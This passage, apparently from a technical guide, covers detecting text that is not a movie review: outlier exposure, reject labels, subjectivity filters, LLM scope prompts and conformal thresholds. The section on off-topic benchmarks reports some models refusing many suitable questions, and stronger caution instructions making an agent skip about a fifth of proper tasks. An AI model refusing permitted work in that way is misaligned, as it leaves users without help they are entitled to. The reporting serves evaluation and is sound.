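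Neither version solves the problem of the mixed review, since exposure makes an even split the target output for news as well.

### Results on ten kinds of unseen text

Hendrycks and colleagues tested outlier exposure on SST, the collection of review excerpts from which SST-2 comes. Their classifier was a small recurrent network, which reads a text one token at a time and updates a running summary. They trained it for five passes over the reviews, then two more with Wikipedia sentences added. They tested it on outside text from ten sources not used in training. The table gives the percentage of real review excerpts wrongly flagged when the detector catches 90% of the outside texts, and the AUROC, also in percent.

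| Outside text | False alarms, MSP alone | False alarms, with exposure | AUROC, MSP alone | AUROC, with exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (sentences based on captions) | 57.3 | 33.4 | 75.7 | 86.8 |
| IMDB (full-length movie reviews) | 83.1 | 32.6 | 54.3 | 85.9 |
| Multi30K (image captions) | 81.3 | 33.0 | 58.5 | 88.3 |
| WMT16 (translation test, probably news) | 76.0 | 17.1 | 60.2 | 92.9 |
| Yelp (restaurant reviews) | 82.0 | 11.3 | 54.2 | 92.7 |
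| Web: questions and answers | 72.6 | 33.6 | 62.7 | 87.2 |
| Web: emails | 68.1 | 26.5 | 68.5 | 90.4 |
| Web: newsgroup posts | 73.8 | 27.2 | 63.8 | 90.1 |
| Web: product reviews | 79.6 | 41.4 | 58.1 | 85.6 |
| Web: blogs | 74.8 | 17.2 | 60.3 | 92.8 |

Exposure reduced false alarms on every source, from an average of 74.9% to 27.3%. (The paper's detailed table gives the second average as 25.3%, but its own rows average 27.3%, which is also the figure in the summary table.)

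The improvement looks large partly because the small network was close to guessing on IMDB and Yelp without exposure. But on WMT16, exposure raised its AUROC to 93%, higher than the 83% that RoBERTa, a much stronger model, reached with MSP alone in the tests described earlier. Even with exposure, a detector that catches 90% of the probable news still rejects about one real review in six. Zhou and colleagues' distance-based detector separated SST-2 from WMT16 more cleanly without any outside examples, though it used a far larger network.

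The IMDB and Yelp results may not benefit a review service. IMDB texts are movie reviews, and both collections express opinions that a sentiment classifier could often label correctly, but exposure to Wikipedia lowered the classifier's confidence on them. Li and colleagues similarly found that an image classifier trained with exposure generalised worse to altered versions of the familiar classes than one trained normally. They attribute this to the method, which trains a model to be uncertain over a large range of inputs.

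Hendrycks and colleagues found that detection improved significantly when they processed the outside texts to look more like the familiar ones. Otherwise, the network may learn little beyond an easy difference in formatting. For example, if the reviews are all in lower case and the Wikipedia sentences are not, the network can tell them apart during training by capital letters alone, but that won't help it flag a news article in lower case.

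Exposure can also improve detectors based on perplexity. Hendrycks and colleagues took language models trained on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of mostly newspaper text, and trained them further to spread their predictions evenly over all tokens on Wikipedia text. This should raise the perplexity of outside text. When the detectors were set to catch 90% of outside text, the false alarm rate, averaged over five kinds of web text, fell from 48.5% to 1.0% for a model that predicts words, but only from 99% to 89% for one that predicts single characters.

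### A third label

The classifier could instead have a third label, "not a review", with its own logit. Training then uses only the ordinary cross-entropy loss, with the outside texts as examples of the third label. The anomaly score is the probability of that label.

This gives the mixed review and the rate-rise story different outputs. The logits in the table below are all invented, and the first two come from the section on confidence.

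| Text | Logits (positive, negative, not a review) | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| The mixed review | 1.2, 0.8, −2 | 58%, 39%, 2% |
| The rate-rise story | 0.3, −0.9, 3 | 6%, 2%, 92% |

The classifier remains unsure about the mixed review's sentiment but not about whether it is a review.

Despite this advantage, Hendrycks and colleagues found that classifiers with a reject label were worse at detecting outside inputs than classifiers trained with exposure and no extra label, but they don't report a comparison on movie reviews. MSP confuses ambiguous reviews with outside text when there are only two sentiment labels, so a reject label may be more useful for movie reviews than in their tests.

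Adding a label to a trained classifier can also disrupt what it has already learned. To add a label without this problem, *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease images, restarted training from general pretrained weights. It could apply outlier exposure to the existing classifier instead, using a low learning rate.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) tested a classifier with a third label for outside text against a separate detector. The classifier judged whether online comments were toxic, and the outside text was movie-review excerpts from SST-2. When both designs were set to accept 95% of the comments, the third-label classifier missed 10.2% of the excerpts and the separate detector missed 8.1%. On ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, the third-label classifier missed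 12.7% and the separate detector missed 14.5%. The separate detector left the original classifier unchanged, so accuracy on the comments stayed at 92%, while the third-label classifiers were two to three points less accurate. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the design matters less than the training examples.

### Filtering out text without opinions

Subjectivity detection separates opinion from factual text. A service could run a subjectivity detector first and send only texts that contain opinions to the sentiment classifier. Pang and Lee trained an early subjectivity detector on review snippets and plot-summary sentences.

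When Pang and Lee used the filter to shorten reviews, the accuracy of a simple sentiment classifier rose from 82.8% to 86.4%. A stronger classifier scored 87.2% on full reviews and 86.4% on the shortened ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The filter therefore kept most of the information useful for classifying sentiment.

Refusing a whole text requires a rule for combining the filter's judgments of its sentences. Suppose the filter mistakes 8% of factual sentences for opinion, in line with the 92% accuracy of Pang and Lee's program, and its mistakes are independent. A news article of 20 factual sentences would then have an 81% chance of containing at least one sentence mistaken for opinion, so a rule that accepts any text with an opinion in it would let most news through. A rule that requires opinions in at least 30% of the sentences would accept fewer than one such article in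 200, but it would also reject some real reviews that mostly retell the plot. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a news-checking tool that similarly rates each text by its percentage of subjective sentences. Averaging can't reduce the error rate for a single sentence, such as each of the four example texts.

Pang and Lee trained their program to exclude plot summaries, so this filter should catch the plot summary, which the other detectors have trouble detecting. It might miss the awards report, because the program's only examples of factual text were sentences about events inside a story, where the word "film" is presumably rare. A sentence that mentions a film and its awards may look more like a review snippet than a plot summary.

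Filters trained on news should do better on the awards report. CheckThat!, an annual competition, asks teams to label sentences from news articles as subjective or objective. Under its guidelines, quoted in *AI Wizards at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), objective sentences include "factual statements" and "reported third-party opinions". The awards report fits both descriptions, because the praise implied by "won" comes from the jury, not the journalist.

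The competition's scores suggest that the task is still difficult. They are macro-F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of a model's positive calls that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds) for each class, then average the two classes. *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 1 on Subjectivity* (Ruggeri, Muti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best of 22 English systems scored 0.81, compared with 0.54 for a simple baseline. The test sentences came from 11 articles on controversial topics, and the human annotators often disagreed about them, with agreement of 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some apparent errors may therefore be matters of opinion. A sentence about interest rates should be easier to classify than most of the test sentences.

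Language models can identify subjective sentences without being trained on the task, but they need clear instructions. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and colleagues (2025), in *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025*, tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, during development. It scored 0.54 with a one-line instruction, 0.66 with the annotation guidelines, and 0.76 with the guidelines and six labelled examples. With the one-line instruction, only 32% of the sentences it labelled subjective were subjective. A RoBERTa classifier trained on the task scored 0.70 but found only 39% of the subjective sentences. In a review service, missing that many subjective sentences would mean refusing many real reviews.

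Guidelines for labeling subjectivity in news also don't quite fit reviews. Under the version that Elbouanani and colleagues gave their models, some statements of the author's own feelings count as objective because nobody can check them. "I was bored for two hours" might therefore count as objective, though it is a clear verdict on a film. Even a perfect subjectivity filter would pass opinions on other topics to the movie-review classifier, such as "But the state's budget is nothing like a credit card," one of the competition's examples of a subjective sentence. Such a filter therefore needs a second check on what the text is about.

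### Why "neutral" is a different answer

Many sentiment systems have a "neutral" label, which can describe either a middling opinion or the absence of one. A reviewer who calls a film watchable but forgettable has an opinion in the middle of the scale. A news report on an interest-rate rise expresses no opinion of any film, so it has no place on the scale, though "neutral" may seem the natural label for it. A mixed review differs from both because it contains strong opinions in opposite directions.

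Using the label "neutral" for both neutral reviews and text that isn't a review causes errors later. Suppose a review site counts "neutral" as three stars. Five rave reviews and five news articles labeled "neutral" would then average four stars, although every reviewer gave the film five.

The label's meaning depends on its training examples. If they are all lukewarm reviews, the classifier doesn't learn how to handle news. If they also include news, the label can be used to reject it, but a service that does so will also reject lukewarm reviews. A developer who wants to reject news and still accept lukewarm reviews needs a separate label for each.

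The name of a reject label can be misleading. Abbas and colleagues call theirs "Neutral", but in one of their tests the texts that should receive it are movie-review excerpts from SST-2. These excerpts all express a positive or negative opinion, because SST-2 leaves out neutral sentences.

The table shows how each design would probably treat the two hardest example texts. These are predictions based on how each design learns, not test results.

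| Design | The awards report | The plot summary |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure with Wikipedia sentences | Refused if the sample includes enough articles about films | Uncertain, because reviews contain similar sentences |
| "Not a review" label with the same sentences | As above | As above |
| Opinion filter trained on snippets and plot summaries | May be accepted because it mentions a film | Refused |
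| Opinion filter trained on news | Refused | Probably refused |
| "Neutral" label trained on lukewarm reviews | Probably labelled "positive" because of "won" | Unpredictable |

The uncertainty about the plot summary comes from contradictory training. Wikipedia's film articles also summarise plots, so exposure to them would push the model towards an even split between "positive" and "negative" on such sentences. Full-length reviews contain similar sentences but train the model to predict one label or the other.

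### Learning the outliers or learning unfamiliarity

A classifier trained to refuse Wikipedia sentences might learn to recognise only Wikipedia. Hendrycks and colleagues found this kind of failure with artificial outliers. When they used images distorted with noise, an image classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new kinds of outlier no better than before.

Outliers from a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce artificial images, were not much better. They raised the average AUROC of a classifier of small photographs from 88.1% to 89.6%, but also raised its false-alarm rate at 95% detection from 32% to 37%. Further training on real, varied images brought the AUROC to 97.2% and the false-alarm rate down to 12%.

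Training on real outliers can also fail when the test images closely resemble the familiar ones. Hendrycks and colleagues used a huge collection of object images as outliers to train a classifier of 365 kinds of scene. They then measured how many familiar scenes were wrongly flagged when the classifier caught 95% of the unfamiliar images. With photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images, that rate fell from 20% to zero. With Places69, a set of photographs of 69 other kinds of scene, it went from 87.3% to 87.5%. The training helped the classifier detect images that weren't scenes, but it had almost no effect on detecting unfamiliar scenes. For a movie-review model, the rate-rise story resembles the house numbers, while the awards report and the plot summary are closer to Places69.

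The reply to this objection is that sufficiently varied real data teaches cues that apply widely. The SST results support this, since emails and restaurant reviews don't closely resemble Wikipedia. Replacing Wikipedia with books from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old texts, raised the average AUROC on SST only from 89.3% to 90.1%. In a test with images, increasing the outlier classes from 10 to 30 raised the area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of detection, from 78.5% to 85.1%. Going from 30 to 50 added only 0.2 points. The researchers also found that they needed only a small fraction of their largest collection.

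Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues found in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2021) that an image classifier can learn to detect outliers from very few examples of them. They trained ordinary two-class classifiers to separate one familiar class from random images of other things, then tested them on classes missing from the training data. With 64 random images as outliers, the classifiers beat earlier methods on a benchmark drawn from ImageNet. With the full set of outliers, their average AUROC was 97.7%, against 85.7% for the previous best method.

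It's unclear whether this applies to text. Ruff and colleagues suggest that a detector can learn so much from each photograph because it contains detail at many scales, from overall shape to fine texture. When they blurred the outlier images slightly, removing the fine detail, detection quickly became worse. A detector may learn far less from a 15-word sentence. They also say they don't consider this approach the solution to anomaly detection in general. Li and colleagues report that, even with images, outlier exposure did not help a classifier of natural photographs detect handwritten digits, probably because digits look so different from photographs.

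The shape of the boundary may also matter. An ordinary classifier's last layer divides the space of embeddings with a flat boundary, with reviews on one side and outliers on the other. A new kind of text that resembles neither could land on the reviews' side, however far it is from any review. Ruff and colleagues therefore also tested a boundary that encloses the familiar data. With *D* for the distance from a central point, the probability that an input is familiar is

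P(familiar) = exp(−D²)

The formula gives 1 at the centre, 0.37 at a distance of 1 and 0.02 at a distance of 2, in every direction. It did about as well as the flat boundary on natural photographs and better on handwritten digits. Hofmann and colleagues use the same formula in the 2026 version of AP-OOD that learns from outliers, with their attention-based distance as *D*. They take outliers from C4, a large collection of web text, and designed the method to work with however many are available.

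### Outliers written by a language model

Web text contains plenty of text like the rate-rise story, but film news and plot summaries are a small part of it. A developer could ask a language model to write more of them. Abbas and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model. To get outside text similar to the familiar data, they showed the model real examples of familiar text and asked it to write something of another kind. To get very different text, such as maths problems, they asked the model for a few examples, then used those to guide it in writing more. They removed invalid and repetitive results before training.

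The table shows the percentage of outside texts that the toxicity classifier failed to flag when set to accept 95% of in-distribution texts. The last column is for a classifier trained on real examples from the same source as the test texts.

| Outside text | MSP, no outliers | Generated outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Movie-review excerpts (SST-2) | 92.3 | 10.2 | 0.06 |
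| Statements about minority groups (ToxiGen) | 92.8 | 12.7 | 4.8 |

Generated outliers were clearly better than none. When a smaller model with 8 billion parameters wrote them, the miss rate on movie reviews rose only to 13.6%. The method did worse when the familiar and outside texts were very similar. A classifier trained on questions and answers about unethical behaviour missed 56% of the questions and answers about sexual content, drugs and weapons, compared with 22% when it had real outliers instead of generated ones.

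These tests don't show that the classifier learned to recognise unfamiliar text in general, because the researchers generated training examples of the same kind of text they planned to test. For SST-2, they asked the model for movie reviews. The classifier then recognised real reviews, so the generated ones were realistic enough to be useful. In a better test of generalisation, a classifier trained on generated maths problems and statements about minority groups caught every programming exercise, although its training had included none. However, programming exercises have a lot in common with maths problems and little in common with online comments.

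Some researchers generate outliers without writing any text. *DROID* (2025), a detector for requests that a digital assistant can't handle, trains on artificial points in embedding space and on real text from other subjects. Artificial points near the familiar data can cover gaps that the collected text leaves, but nobody can read them to check whether they represent something the system should refuse.

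Generated text is most useful to the movie-review service's developers when they know which mistakes they want to prevent. They could generate reports of film awards, box-office figures and casting announcements to train on, then test the classifier on real ones. Plot summaries are riskier to use as outliers, because a classifier that learns to refuse them may also refuse reviews that mostly retell the story.

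## Asking a large language model whether the text is a review

A general-purpose language model can classify sentiment without training on labelled reviews. The developer writes an instruction, called a prompt, that describes the task and the permitted answers, then adds the text and reads the model's reply. *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (2024) cites earlier work in which models given a few worked examples in the prompt correctly labelled 95–98% of texts in the SST-2, IMDB and Yelp datasets.

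A large language model's pretraining text includes plenty of news, film listings and box-office reports, so a test for text unlike the training data would probably flag none of the four example texts. It is more useful to test whether a text falls within the task that the prompt describes.

### The written scope as a definition of normal

A distance-based detector treats text as normal if it is close to the training reviews. Its idea of a review therefore depends on features of those reviews that nobody chose, such as their length and how much plot they retell. A prompt can instead define a review explicitly, for example "The text must give the writer's opinion of a film." This definition excludes plot summaries, even if real reviews contain a lot of plot, and allows reviews of any length.

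*A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) defines such a check as a function F(S, U), where S is the written scope and U is the user's text. The function returns 1 if U is off-topic and 0 otherwise. If the service starts to accept reviews of television series, the developer only has to edit S, whereas a detector trained on film reviews would need new reviews to train on.

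A short description can leave out a lot, though. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audits a collection of scanned documents whose "budget" category also contains requests for campaign contributions and cheque stubs. The category name doesn't indicate this, so the audit prompted language models in three ways: with category names alone, with definitions based on the collection, and with dictionary definitions. The word "review" is also unclear in some cases, such as a paragraph from the middle of a review that only describes the plot. In a training sample, that paragraph counts as a review because of where it came from, but in a prompt, the model has to decide unless the description specifies whether such paragraphs count.

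### Three prompts and the four example texts

The simplest prompt is "Is this movie review positive or negative?" A second design adds "not a review" as a third answer. A third design first asks "Does this text contain an opinion?" and uses the two-label prompt only if the answer is "yes". The table shows predicted replies from a capable model, not test results.

| Text | Two labels | With "not a review" | Opinion question first |
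|---|---|---|---|
| The mixed review | Probably "positive" | Probably "positive" | Yes, then probably "positive" |
| The rate-rise story | Either label, or a reply that the text is not a review | "Not a review" | No |
| The awards report | "Positive" | Probably "not a review" | No, unless the model counts the awards as praise |
| The plot summary | Either label | Probably "not a review" | Probably no |

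Like the two-label softmax, the two-label prompt has no output for "neither". It also describes the text as a movie review. A language model can still reply that the text is not a review, but a program that expects one word may record that reply as an error. The RVL-CDIP audit counted replies that named no category as errors, which is reasonable for measuring accuracy, but a review service should treat them as possible signs that the text is not a review.

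The third answer works like a trained "not a review" label but needs no training examples. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) uses the same design for dialogue systems. Its prompts list the known kinds of request and define an out-of-scope label, so detection needs no extra step. The design fails if the model doesn't give the third answer when it should, or gives it for reviews that are merely hard to label.

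Like a subjectivity filter, the opinion question lets through opinions on any subject. It can also let through ordinary news, because news writing often contains evaluative language, as *XplaiNLP at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) points out. If the rate-rise story called the rise "long overdue", the model might well answer yes. Asking "Does the writer give an opinion of a film?" would fix both cases, but it might reject a review that only implies its verdict, such as "I checked my watch four times."

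Asking two questions also creates two chances for error. If 97% of real reviews pass the first question and 95% of those get the right label from the second, only about 92% of real reviews are labeled correctly.

### When every offered label is wrong

*LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* tested whether models detect that no label fits. The researchers took multiple-choice questions about children's stories, removed the correct answer and tried three prompts. One gave no hint, one listed "none-of-them" among the options, and one mentioned "none-of-them" in the instruction. The table gives the percentage of acceptable responses. Four people answered a sample of the same questions.

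| Condition | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer present | 98.7 | 98.3 | 100 |
| Removed, no hint | 41.3 | 60.3 | 93 |
| Removed, "none-of-them" as an option | 80.2 | 49.8 | 96 |
| Removed, "none-of-them" in the instruction | 80.4 | 62.2 | 97 |

The same models did far worse at classifying bank customers' questions, which had 77 possible labels. After the researchers removed the correct label, GPT-4o answered "none-of-them" at most 6% of the time. But some of the 76 remaining labels were close in meaning to the missing one, and GPT-4o had chosen correctly only 69% of the time when the right label was there. An article about interest rates is much further in meaning from "positive review" than one banking question is from another.

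The researchers also checked whether the extra option makes models miss correct answers. It made little difference on the story questions, where GPT-4o went from 98.7% to 99.6% and Claude 3 Opus from 98.3% to 97.6%. On a much harder task, choosing the equation missing from a research paper, the small Llama 3 8B fell from 30% to 15%. A strong model would therefore probably not reject many clear reviews, though it might be more likely to reject the mixed review.

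These models date from 2024, but newer ones still make the mistake. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct answer from 1,118 mathematics questions and let models reply "ABSTAIN". Even when told to abstain if no choice was correct, GPT-5 chose a wrong option 11.6% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 20.7%. Lack of knowledge explains little of this, since the rates were still 10.2% and 19.4% on questions that each model had answered correctly in every earlier run.

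The wording of the instruction had a large effect. The next table gives the percentage of wrong choices on questions the model had reliably solved.

| Model | Told only the scoring rule | Told to abstain if unsure | Told to abstain if no choice is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5 | 21.5 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1 | 48.2 | 27.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.2 | 32.5 | 9.1 |

The instruction "If you are unsure" would also be wrong for a review service, because it could make the model reject a mixed review.

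Some of the choices counted in the first column may have been sensible gambles. A correct answer earned 4 points and a wrong one lost 1, so choosing an option raises the expected score whenever the model's estimated chance of being right is above 20%. However, the size of the penalty seems to have had little influence. Raising it from 0.5 to 2 points moves the break-even chance from 11% to 33%, but with the clearest instruction, no model's rate changed by more than 1.5 percentage points across the penalties tested.

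Testing on mathematics may also exaggerate the problem. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) describes models that kept recalculating until they matched a listed number instead of choosing "something else". This kind of failure affected about 29% of Gemma's multiple-choice outputs and 14% of Llama's. A model deciding whether a news story about a rate rise is a film review has no calculation to redo. Yet GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option 46.5% of the time on a smaller set of questions from many subjects, so the problem isn't confined to mathematics.

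### Requests outside a stated task

Tests of chatbots with a narrow job are closer to the review case. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 assistants, such as a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each had instructions describing its role, what it could answer and what it had to refuse. Each then received 50 suitable English questions and 3,351 exam questions unrelated to its job.

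| Model | Suitable questions accepted (%) | Exam questions refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1 | 99.3 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 99.6 | 69.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8 | 97.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 |

The best results would be very good for a review service, and the models needed no sample of suitable questions to learn from. But the test is easy because it contains nothing like the plot summary. An exam question sent to a bank helper is as clearly out of scope as the rate-rise story, and the researchers kept only suitable questions that all three annotators judged to be in scope.

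Among the smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered most of the exam questions, which it should have refused, while GPT-4o mini refused a third of the suitable questions. Letting a model reason before answering didn't reliably help. It raised one Qwen-3 model's refusal rate from 82% to 99.5% but cut another's from 97% to 38%.

Real users' requests are harder to classify. *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (Arora, Jain and Merugu, 2024) tested seven Claude and Mistral models on six datasets, mostly of queries to shopping assistants and customer-service bots. The best model, Mistral Large, caught 64% of out-of-scope requests on average, and Claude 3 Haiku caught 60%. SetFit, a small fine-tuned classifier, caught 49% after extra training on sentences with keywords deleted or scrambled. Without that extra training, SetFit caught 80% on one dataset, more than any of the language models.

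Arora and colleagues also varied the labels in a controlled experiment. Using broader labels, or more of them, made the language models worse at spotting out-of-scope requests but affected SetFit much less. This is another reason to prefer "gives an opinion of a film" to "contains an opinion". They also tried removing the out-of-scope answer from the prompt and asking Mistral 7B for its best in-scope label, then comparing the model's internal representation of the request with those of training examples for that label. This improved accuracy by more than five points, but the method again requires a training sample.

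### AD-LLM and the value of naming the anomaly

In *AD-LLM*, Yang, Nian and colleagues (2024) tested prompted models on anomaly detection. They treated one category in each of five text collections as the anomaly. The prompt named the normal categories and asked for a short explanation followed by an anomaly score from 0 to 1. A second version also named the anomaly. The table compares the AUROC (%) of GPT-4o with that of the best of 18 detectors trained on normal texts.

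| Collection (anomaly) | Normal categories named | Anomaly named too | Best trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (world news) | 93.3 | 92.9 | 92.3 |
| BBC News (entertainment) | 95.7 | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| IMDB (negative reviews) | 93.5 | 96.7 | 73.7 |
| N24 News (food) | 76.7 | 99.0 | 83.2 |
| Text messages (spam) | 79.4 | 98.6 | 94.0 |

The paper's conclusion that GPT-4o consistently outperforms the trained detectors holds only when the prompt names the anomaly. When the prompt listed only the normal categories, GPT-4o beat the best trained detector on two of the five collections. This comparison puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage, because the best trained detector differs between collections and nobody would know in advance which to use. The "anomalies" in the IMDB collection are negative movie reviews, so that result mainly shows that GPT-4o can recognise sentiment and is little evidence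 about news.

A loosely defined scope makes it hard to recognize text that falls outside it. The 23 normal categories in N24 News include travel, health and style, any of which could cover an article about food. Telling the model that food was the anomaly removed the difficulty. Listing "news reports and plot summaries" as examples of text to refuse should help a review service in the same way, but only with the kinds of text its developers have thought of. Training on outliers has a similar limit.

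Longer descriptions of the categories, which the models wrote themselves, had mixed effects. They raised GPT-4o's AUROC on N24 News from 76.7% to 87.9% when the prompt covered only the normal categories. But they lowered Llama 3.1 8B's AUROC from 87.8% to 79.0% when the prompt also described the anomaly.

### Stated confidence and token probabilities

If the model answers only "review" or "not a review", the developer has no score to set a threshold on. The developer can ask for a numerical score instead, as AD-LLM did. Its AUROC results show that such scores can rank texts well, although Yang and colleagues warn that models are often overconfident.

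The numbers also depend on details of the prompt. When Llama 3.1 had to give its score before its explanation, it always returned 0. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did not have this problem. AD-LLM's instructions also called for higher scores when the model was confident in its decision, so a model could give a high score to a text it was sure was normal. It would be clearer to ask, "How likely is it that this text is not a movie review?"

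Llama 3.1 gave no usable score for 552 of about 32,000 AG News texts, sometimes because it repeated itself until it reached the length limit. In one case it kept reconsidering whether a sentence about a tour company belonged under sports. The published results exclude these failures, but a service would have to handle such texts, and they may be the ones that fit no category.

The developer can instead read the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers, where the provider makes them available:

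score(x) = P("not a review") / [P("positive") + P("negative") + P("not a review")]

This gives a continuous score from a single reply, but the probabilities may cluster near 0 and 1. *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (2025) found such "spiky" distributions in tasks where several labels can apply at once, and concluded that they are hard to interpret as confidence. The clustering is probably worse if the model writes out its reasoning first, because the reasoning has usually settled the answer by then.

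### How much depends on the wording

Rewording a prompt can shift a model's balance between missed cases and false alarms without making it better at telling cases apart. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested this on agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools and should hold back when a request is unclear or impossible. With a stronger instruction to check before acting, Claude Opus 4.7 rightly held back in 93% of cases, up from 79%, but the share of proper tasks it carried out fell by about 20 percentage points. A standard measure of how well it separated the two kinds of task rose only from 1.73 to 1.77. Gemini 3 Flash, which had held back too rarely, benefited from the same instruction, though its false alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 11.5%.

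The position of instructions in the prompt also matters. Lei and colleagues added a reminder after the user's question to go back to the original instructions. With the reminder, Llama 3.3 refused 98% of exam questions, up from 70%, and still accepted 98% of suitable ones. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted only 57% of suitable questions with the same reminder, down from 97%. A developer therefore has to test each combination of prompt and model on both real reviews and news, and test again when the provider replaces the model.

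### What a prompted check costs

Arora and colleagues found SetFit about 56 times faster than Claude 3 Haiku, the language model they rated best overall. They then built a hybrid that called the language model only when SetFit's predictions varied from run to run. On the datasets where training and test queries came from the same source, the hybrid came within about two points of the language model's overall score in roughly half the time. This approach could fail on the awards report, because a small classifier may give the same wrong answer on every run, and the report would then never reach the language model.

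Price matters less for short texts. The story questions in *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* averaged about 400 tokens each, and running 4,000 of them through GPT-4o cost about $8 in 2024, or about $2,000 per million texts. If the language model already labels the sentiment, adding "not a review" to its prompt costs almost nothing extra, but a separate opinion question requires a second request for every text.

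A small model can also check a text against a written scope. The guardrail methodology fine-tunes an embedding model with 33 million parameters, a fraction of RoBERTa's size, that takes the scope and the text and returns an off-topic score. *DROID* notes that smaller, well-adapted models remain competitive, and that large ones are often too slow or need too much memory to route requests in real time. To detect opinion, the news-checking tool in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* uses a trained classifier with an F1 score of 0.78 on English sentences.

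### Whether to replace the learned score

The best argument for a written scope is that it can spell out the distinction the service needs, such as rejecting plot summaries but accepting mixed reviews. People can also read and debate it.

However, a vague written scope can cause errors that go unnoticed. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) points out that an expert annotator will ask about an unclear case, while a language model returns a plausible label, which the paper calls "silent failure". In *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), which uses a scheme for classifying events such as assassinations and attacks on civilians, Llama 3.3 70B correctly labelled only 42% of the events that belonged under "Other". The researchers traced some of the errors to defects in the written definitions, including an unclear boundary between "Other" and "Assassination". "Not a review" is also a leftover category,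 so the scope needs to define the boundary between a review and a film report clearly.

A text can also fall within the written scope but be one that a particular classifier handles badly. Suppose a language model screens texts for a small classifier trained on SST-2 excerpts. A 2,000-word review written as a sarcastic letter to the director is within the scope and should pass, but it is unlike anything in the small classifier's training data, so the classifier may mislabel it. A distance score could catch that review. If the language model labels the sentiment itself, this case matters less, and the main reason to keep a learned score is cost.

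## Setting the threshold and acting on a flag

To flag text using an anomaly score, developers must choose a threshold. The developers of a movie-review service usually have plenty of reviews but few examples of the other texts that will arrive. They can measure how often a threshold flags real reviews, but not how often it fails to flag other text, such as news. Dietterich (2021) explains in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence Part 3* that setting a threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate requires only familiar data, while setting one to catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs also requires a sample of scores from such inputs.

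### A threshold from held-out reviews

The developers set aside some reviews before training and score them afterwards, because the training reviews would score as too familiar. Under the nearest-neighbour score, for example, every training review is at distance zero from itself.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse a simple way to compare a new text with *n* held-out ones:

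p = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

If 9 of 999 held-out reviews score at least as high as the new text, the text's p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.01. The system flags every text with a p-value at or below a chosen level, such as 0.01.

This limits false alarms. If the new text is a review from the same source as the 999 held-out reviews, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 texts. Only the top ten ranks give a p-value of 0.01 or less, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. Ties can only lower that chance. This holds for any score that the developers fix before they look at the held-out reviews.

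The table applies the formula to the invented Mahalanobis distances from the section on embeddings, assuming that reviews follow a normal distribution there.

| Text | Held-out reviews scoring at least as high, of 999 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The plot summary | 286 | 0.287 |
| The mixed review | 134 | 0.135 |
| The awards report | 38 | 0.039 |
| The rate-rise story | 0 | 0.001 |

A level of 0.01 flags only the rate-rise story, while a level of 0.05 also flags the awards report.

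The p-value can't fall below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of held-out reviews. With 50 reviews the minimum is about 0.02, so a detector with a threshold of 0.01 would never flag anything.

The 1% limit is also an average over all the held-out samples the developers might have drawn. The true false-alarm rate varies from sample to sample, following a known distribution (a beta distribution, if there are no ties). With 999 held-out reviews and a target of 1%, the rate falls between about 0.5% and 1.6% nine times out of ten. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked this on photographs of house numbers, using 53 separate held-out sets of 10,000 images, and the rates varied almost exactly as the theory predicts. They point out that published AUROC and false-alarm figures also come from finite samples and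 can be too optimistic for the same reason.

Bates and colleagues offer a stricter version for developers relying on a single held-out sample. It raises each p-value enough that, with 90% probability, the limit holds for that sample at every level. With 1,000 held-out texts, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038, so the detector flags fewer texts.

### No limit on misses

A detector that scored texts at random would satisfy the guarantee. At a level of 0.01, it would flag 1% of reviews and 1% of news.

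Real detectors can come close to this even when their AUROC looks respectable. In *SCOPE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed scores from the hidden layers of large language models and set thresholds on held-out familiar texts, with a 5% false-alarm target. With newsgroup posts as the familiar texts and sentence pairs from a reasoning test as the outside ones, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 84% but caught none of the outside texts. Both results would occur if every outside text scored higher than about 84% of the familiar ones but lower than the top 5%.

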